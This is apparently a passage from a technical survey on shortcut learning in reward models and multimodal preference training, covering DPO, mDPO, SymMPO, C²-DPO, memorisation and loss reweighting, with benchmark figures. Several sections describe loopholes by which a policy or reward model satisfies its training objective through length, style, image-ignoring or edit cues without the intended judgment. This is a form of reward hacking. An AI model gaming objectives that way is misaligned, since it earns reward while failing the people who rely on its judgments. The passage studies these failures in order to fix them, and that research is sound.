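When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed the sensitivities only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 69.0% to 66.4%. Updating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%. An untrained reward model hasn't learned any preferences yet, so its sensitivity to a rewrite can't predict which pairs will later teach it a shortcut. The method rewrites only chosen responses, so it can miss cues in rejected ones.

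*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) takes another approach. It splits the network's internal representation into two parts, lets the reward depend on only one, and trains the other to contain no information about the reward.

With some preference data, a reward model gains little from training on whole responses. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on only the beginning of each response. With one dataset, accuracy on RewardBench was 75.85% after training on full responses and 76.35% after training on the first 40%. With another, it was 65.96% for full responses and 72.16% for the first half. The endings evidently added little that helped on this benchmark, though this doesn't prove that a model trained on full responses ignores them.

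### What reward models memorise

A reward model that prefers longer responses gets some training pairs wrong, but it can still lower its loss on those pairs by memorising them. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured memorisation by training a 1-billion-parameter reward model separately on 25 random subsets of the same data, with each preference pair in 20 of the subsets. It defines memorisation of a pair as the average probability that models trained on the pair give to the annotator's choice, minus the average for models trained without it.

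One of their two datasets is also named PRISM but is unrelated to Ye and colleagues' method. Its responses come from 21 language models, and the identity of the model behind each response was among the best predictors of the reward model's performance. In both datasets, the reward models learned patterns that have little to do with what makes a response good. In the PRISM dataset, they favored the style of certain language models and memorized the cases where a usually preferred model lost. In the other, they memorized the preferences of people who joined in a second wave of recruitment.

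On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too much on length and on whether a response complied with the request. They tended to memorise exceptions to these patterns, such as refusals and very short chosen responses, some a single word long. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned to judge a response in relation to its prompt.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models mostly memorised easy pairs, where people rated the chosen response far above the rejected one. They consider this a waste of capacity because memorisation would be more useful for close decisions. However, the training objective for the PRISM dataset used the size of the rating gap, which could explain part of the pattern there.

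These findings are associations, and each estimate for unseen pairs is based on only five training runs. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. If the findings hold more widely, a test set drawn from the same annotators and language models as the training data will make a reward model look better than it is. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest holding out whole groups of users or whole language models for testing.

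## Preference training that ignores the image

A model can still read the question and both responses after the image is deleted, whereas deleting the whole prompt would leave the responses with nothing to answer. Researchers can therefore repeat a whole training run without the images to see how much they contributed, which in several experiments was surprisingly little.

### How DPO learns from a preference pair

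The clearest case comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model because it reads the formula for the best policy backwards. Any policy π is the best policy for the reward

r(x, y) = beta log(π(y | x)/π0(y | x)) + beta log Z(x),

where π0 is the starting model and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Write h(x, y) for the first part. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. When we put this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, Z(x) cancels because both responses have the same prompt, which leaves

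sp(-(h(x, w) - h(x, l))).

With a beta of 0.1, a policy that has made w twenty times as likely and l half as likely has a gap of 0.37 and a loss of 0.526.

If the prompt includes an image m, the loss becomes sp(-(h(m, w) - h(m, l))), where the notation omits the question. Both terms contain the same image, so the policy can ignore it for the same reason that a reward model can ignore the prompt.

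A policy that ignores the images during preference training still uses them afterward as much as the starting model did. If h depends on the image only through a constant, training makes some responses more likely and others less likely than under the starting model, by the same factors for every image. The policy has therefore learned nothing about images from the preference pairs.

### Training without the images

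In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model that reads images and text, on 10,000 preference pairs. They then repeated the training with every image deleted. On MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions about images that GPT-4 scores from 0 to 6, the version trained without images did about as well as the version trained with them, or slightly better.

They conclude that DPO may teach a model to disregard the image. The experiment shows only that the images added little to the training, which doesn't mean the trained model ignores images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with a reward for correct answers. Replacing every training image with a grey rectangle still gave 52% of the normal improvement, and 78% with a 7-billion-parameter model. But when they removed the images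 at test time, none of the 3-billion-parameter models beat the untrained one by more than 0.05 in accuracy. Training on grey rectangles had therefore improved the models' answers to questions with an image present, even though they couldn't have learned anything from the training images.

### A comparison that only the image can decide

The remedy in *MDPO*, a method called mDPO, adds a term that keeps the question and the chosen response fixed and changes the image:

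sp(-(h(m, w) - h(m', w))).

Here m' is a random crop of the original image m, meant to contain too little information to support the response. mDPO also adds an anchor, sp(-h(m, w)), which discourages the policy from making the chosen response less likely than it was at the start. Ordinary DPO allows this as long as the likelihood of the rejected response drops even more.

The table gives the results for Bunny. Object HalBench measures how often a description of an image mentions an object that isn't there.

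| Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 0.58 | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 0.56 | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 0.53 | 40.3% |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 0.48 | 34.3% |
| mDPO (all three) | 2.96 | 0.42 | 27.0% |

The drop in the hallucination rate on MMHalBench from 0.56 to 0.42 is about 14 answers out of 96, so small differences in those columns mean little. The drop on Object HalBench, with 300 descriptions, is much too large to be chance. The image term alone raises the score more than the anchor alone, but together they raise it by 0.68, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. One plausible reason is that the policy can satisfy the image term by making w less likely with both images, as long as the probability of w falls further with the crop, and the anchor discourages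 this.

About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHalBench comes from one of the eight question types, questions that assume something false about the image. The score on these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17. A model that follows the text will accept the false assumption, so learning to check the image should help most here. However, on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, the share of real objects that Bunny mentioned fell from 74.1% with DPO to 67.4% with mDPO, so some hallucinations may have disappeared because the model said less.

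### How the image term compares with self-comparison

PIT's self-comparison terms and mDPO's image term work the same way. Each compares two cases that differ only in the neglected input, so the term stays at log 2 if the model ignores that input.

PIT needs no new data for its comparisons, because it only copies a response. mDPO has to construct an image that is meant to be worse than the original but may not be. If the question is about a dog and the cropped image still shows the dog, mDPO's term trains the policy to respond to a difference that doesn't matter to the question.

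The image term also has a loophole, much like PIT's copy detector. Suppose that h(m, w) = 2 and h(m, l) = 1 with the original image, and h(m', w) = 0 and h(m', l) = -1 with the crop. The image term's loss is only 0.127, but w leads l by 1 with either image, so the choice between them still ignores the image. The policy has only learned to make both responses less likely when given the crop.

*MDPO* compares several ways to make the worse image. Small crops scored 2.96 on MMHalBench and unrelated images 2.81, which the paper attributes to unrelated images being too easy to recognise. *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead makes 30 copies of the image, each with a random 9% hidden, and keeps the one least similar to the original, as measured by CLIP, a network that represents images as vectors. With LLaVA-v1.5-7B, another open model, this method scored 3.02, compared with 2.81 without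 the image term. Ordinary crops, rotations or hidden blocks scored between 2.47 and 2.69. These differences are on 96 questions, but they suggest that a badly chosen image can be worse than no image term.

### Disputes over what to compare

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object to the mathematics of the image term. In ordinary DPO, Z cancels because both responses have the same prompt and image. With two images, the difference in reward is

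h(m, w) - h(m', w) + beta (log Z(m) - log Z(m')),

and mDPO leaves out the last part. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) makes the same objection and describes the leftover as an uncontrollable offset that differs for each training example.

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because preference pairs fix a DPO reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt and image. A developer may therefore take h itself as the reward, which makes Z equal to 1 for every image and leaves no extra term. This reward can't express that every response is worse with one image than with another, because the policy's probabilities must add up to one with each image. The image term is a sensible way to train a policy but a poor model of how people would compare images.

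Liu, Song and colleagues avoid the problem with a method called SymMPO. They pair each image m with a similar image m' and write a good response for each, w and w'. The loss requires w to beat w' with the first image and w' to beat w with the second:

sp(-(h(m, w) - h(m, w'))) + sp(-(h(m', w') - h(m', w))).

Each term involves only one image, so both Z's cancel. As in the Paris and Rome example, but with images in place of questions, a policy whose preference is the same for both images can't get the sum below 2 log 2, or 1.386. This closes the loophole in mDPO's image term, but each pair now needs a second image and a good response to it.

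They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with all three methods on the same 21,400 image-prompt pairs:

| Training | MMHalBench score | AMBER accuracy | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.44 | 71.3% | 12.9% |
| mDPO | 2.71 | 80.6% | 19.9% |
| SymMPO | 2.89 | 82.6% | 19.5% |

AMBER accuracy here is measured on questions with definite answers, and both methods that contrast images did much better on it than DPO. On Object HalBench both did worse than DPO, the opposite of the result in *MDPO*. Liu, Song and colleagues suspect their training data is the cause, because it relied on machine-written captions that gave an overview of each image and missed fine details. That could explain why all three methods would struggle with detailed descriptions, but not why DPO struggled least.

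A third approach compares the preference itself with and without extra information. *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures how far w leads l when the model is given a helpful caption along with the image, then subtracts the lead without the caption. The difference was close to zero for models trained with DPO and two of its variants. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem, because the model still had the image that the caption described.

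Their method, C²-DPO, adds the loss sp(-(lead with caption - lead without caption)). All the Z's cancel here too. The new term alone didn't help. On Object HalBench, LLaVA's hallucination rate was 5.9% with or without the term, and the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B's rose from 2.5% to 3.5%. A policy can satisfy the term by getting worse without the caption. When they also trained the policy to prefer w without the caption, the rates fell to 4.8% and 1.6%. The benchmark has 300 descriptions, so these improvements over DPO amount to about three responses each.

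The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Added comparison | New data needed | How a model could satisfy it without the intended judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | w scores higher against l than against its own copy | None | Recognise copies |
| mDPO | w gains more with the image than with a crop | A worse image | Make all likely responses rarer with a crop |
| SymMPO | w beats w' with one image and loses with another | A similar image and a good response to it | Match rough topics, if the images differ enough |
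| C²-DPO | w leads l by more with a caption than without | A caption | Judge worse without the caption |

### Reward models that read only the text

Deleting the images reveals the same weakness in reward models for images. Li and colleagues built single-response reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open model that reads images, using three preference datasets. GPT-4V labelled the pairs in VLFeedback, people corrected a model's errors in RLHF-V, and the rejected responses in POVID are good answers with false details inserted.

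When the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Removing them only at test time, from models that had trained with them, lowered it by 2.8 points. On POVID, a model that never saw an image was right on 99.5% of pairs, presumably because the inserted details read differently from the rest of the answer. Length explains only part of the text-only models' accuracy, which fell only slightly when the test sets were balanced so that chosen and rejected responses were equally long.

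The standard models, which had trained with images, did worse on other datasets, averaging 91.4% on their own test sets and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID went from 100% on its own test set to 47.8% on RLHF-V, which is worse than guessing. More data didn't help much. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback prompts averaged 78.8% on the other datasets, and one trained on 79,000 averaged 79.3%.

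A drop like this could have many causes, since the datasets differ in their annotators and questions. To isolate the effect of the text, Li and colleagues trained a text-only model on the same data and split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs that model got right and the pairs it got wrong. They then measured how much the standard model's accuracy fell from the first group to the second, which they call shortcut-failure degradation. The drop averaged 39.5 points and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5.

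Even a perfect judge would show some gap, because both models will fail on pairs with wrong labels. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and the text-only model identifies the better response 70% of the time, whether the label is right or wrong. A perfect judge would then agree with 95% of the labels that the text-only model agrees with and 79% of the rest, a gap of 16 points. Wrong labels could therefore explain the smallest gaps that Li and colleagues found, but the average gap of 39.5 points is hard to explain without a shared reliance on the text.

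High text-only accuracy isn't always a fault, because a reward model for images also has to judge whether an answer is clear, complete or safe, and it can judge much of that from the text. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that adding text-only preference data improved reward models for images. Relying on the text is harmful when the text predicts the label only in the training data.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

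Li and colleagues' remedy keeps the data and changes how much each pair counts. They train a text-only model alongside the main one and multiply the main model's loss on each pair by

L_text/(L_main + L_text),

where L_text and L_main are the two models' losses on that pair. If the text-only model gets a pair wrong, with a loss of 2.0, and the main model's loss is 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If the text-only model's loss is only 0.1, the weight falls to 0.17. If both models do badly, with a loss of 2.0 each, it is 0.5, so the method puts less emphasis on pairs that may simply have the wrong label. After training, the developer discards the text-only model, so scoring costs no more than before.

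Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the original ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gains were smaller with 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter models, at 6.4 and 6.8 points. The reweighted models also chose better answers. The score on MM-Vet, a test of visual question answering, was 43.4 without any selection. With the RLHF-V data, picking the best of 64 answers with the standard reward model lowered the score to 39.9, while picking with the reweighted model raised it to 44.5.

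Reweighting resembles DynaCF, which gives less weight to pairs whose reward gap depends on style. Reweighting needs no constructed images, unlike mDPO, but it can only emphasise pairs already in the dataset. In a dataset like POVID, the text-only model is almost never wrong, so there are few pairs to emphasise.

### Building data that requires the image

If the dataset has too few pairs that need the image, developers have to make some. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) take a caption from the web and change one detail, such as making a red fence blue. The original is the chosen response and the edited version is the rejected one. They also tried using captions of other images as the rejected responses, much as RRM uses responses from other prompts. A reward model trained on these pairs reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse than the untrained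 model on a benchmark, because it had learned to rely on length and style. Changing one detail avoids most differences in length and style, though judging by POVID, a model may learn to recognise the edits themselves.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues went further and made the text useless for finding the answer. Their training images show labelled points on a grid, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Most scenes are paired with another that has the same question but a different answer, so a model that ignores the image can't get both right. After 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new, more crowded scenes rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. When the researchers compared the two training methods after 30 steps, training on grey rectangles, which had worked well on geometry problems, gave almost none of this gain.

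They also kept the images and added a caption from which the model could read the answer. The model earned as much reward in training, but its accuracy on new scenes without captions rose by only 12 points, compared with 32 for the model trained without captions. Including an image therefore doesn't make a model learn from it if the model can earn the same reward more easily from the text. It is less clear whether this applies to photographs, because it is much harder to ensure that the answer can't be inferred from any of the text.

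Rewarding a model directly for using the right input can also fail. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) studies models that let an image influence their answers to questions about a sound. Six variants of reinforcement learning failed to remove this influence. The researchers also considered rewarding answers that changed when they swapped the sound and stayed the same when they swapped the image, but they never trained with this reward because it would always have been zero. Once the model had written its response, its final answer depended far more on that text than on the sound or the image, so swapping either one had too little effect to reward.
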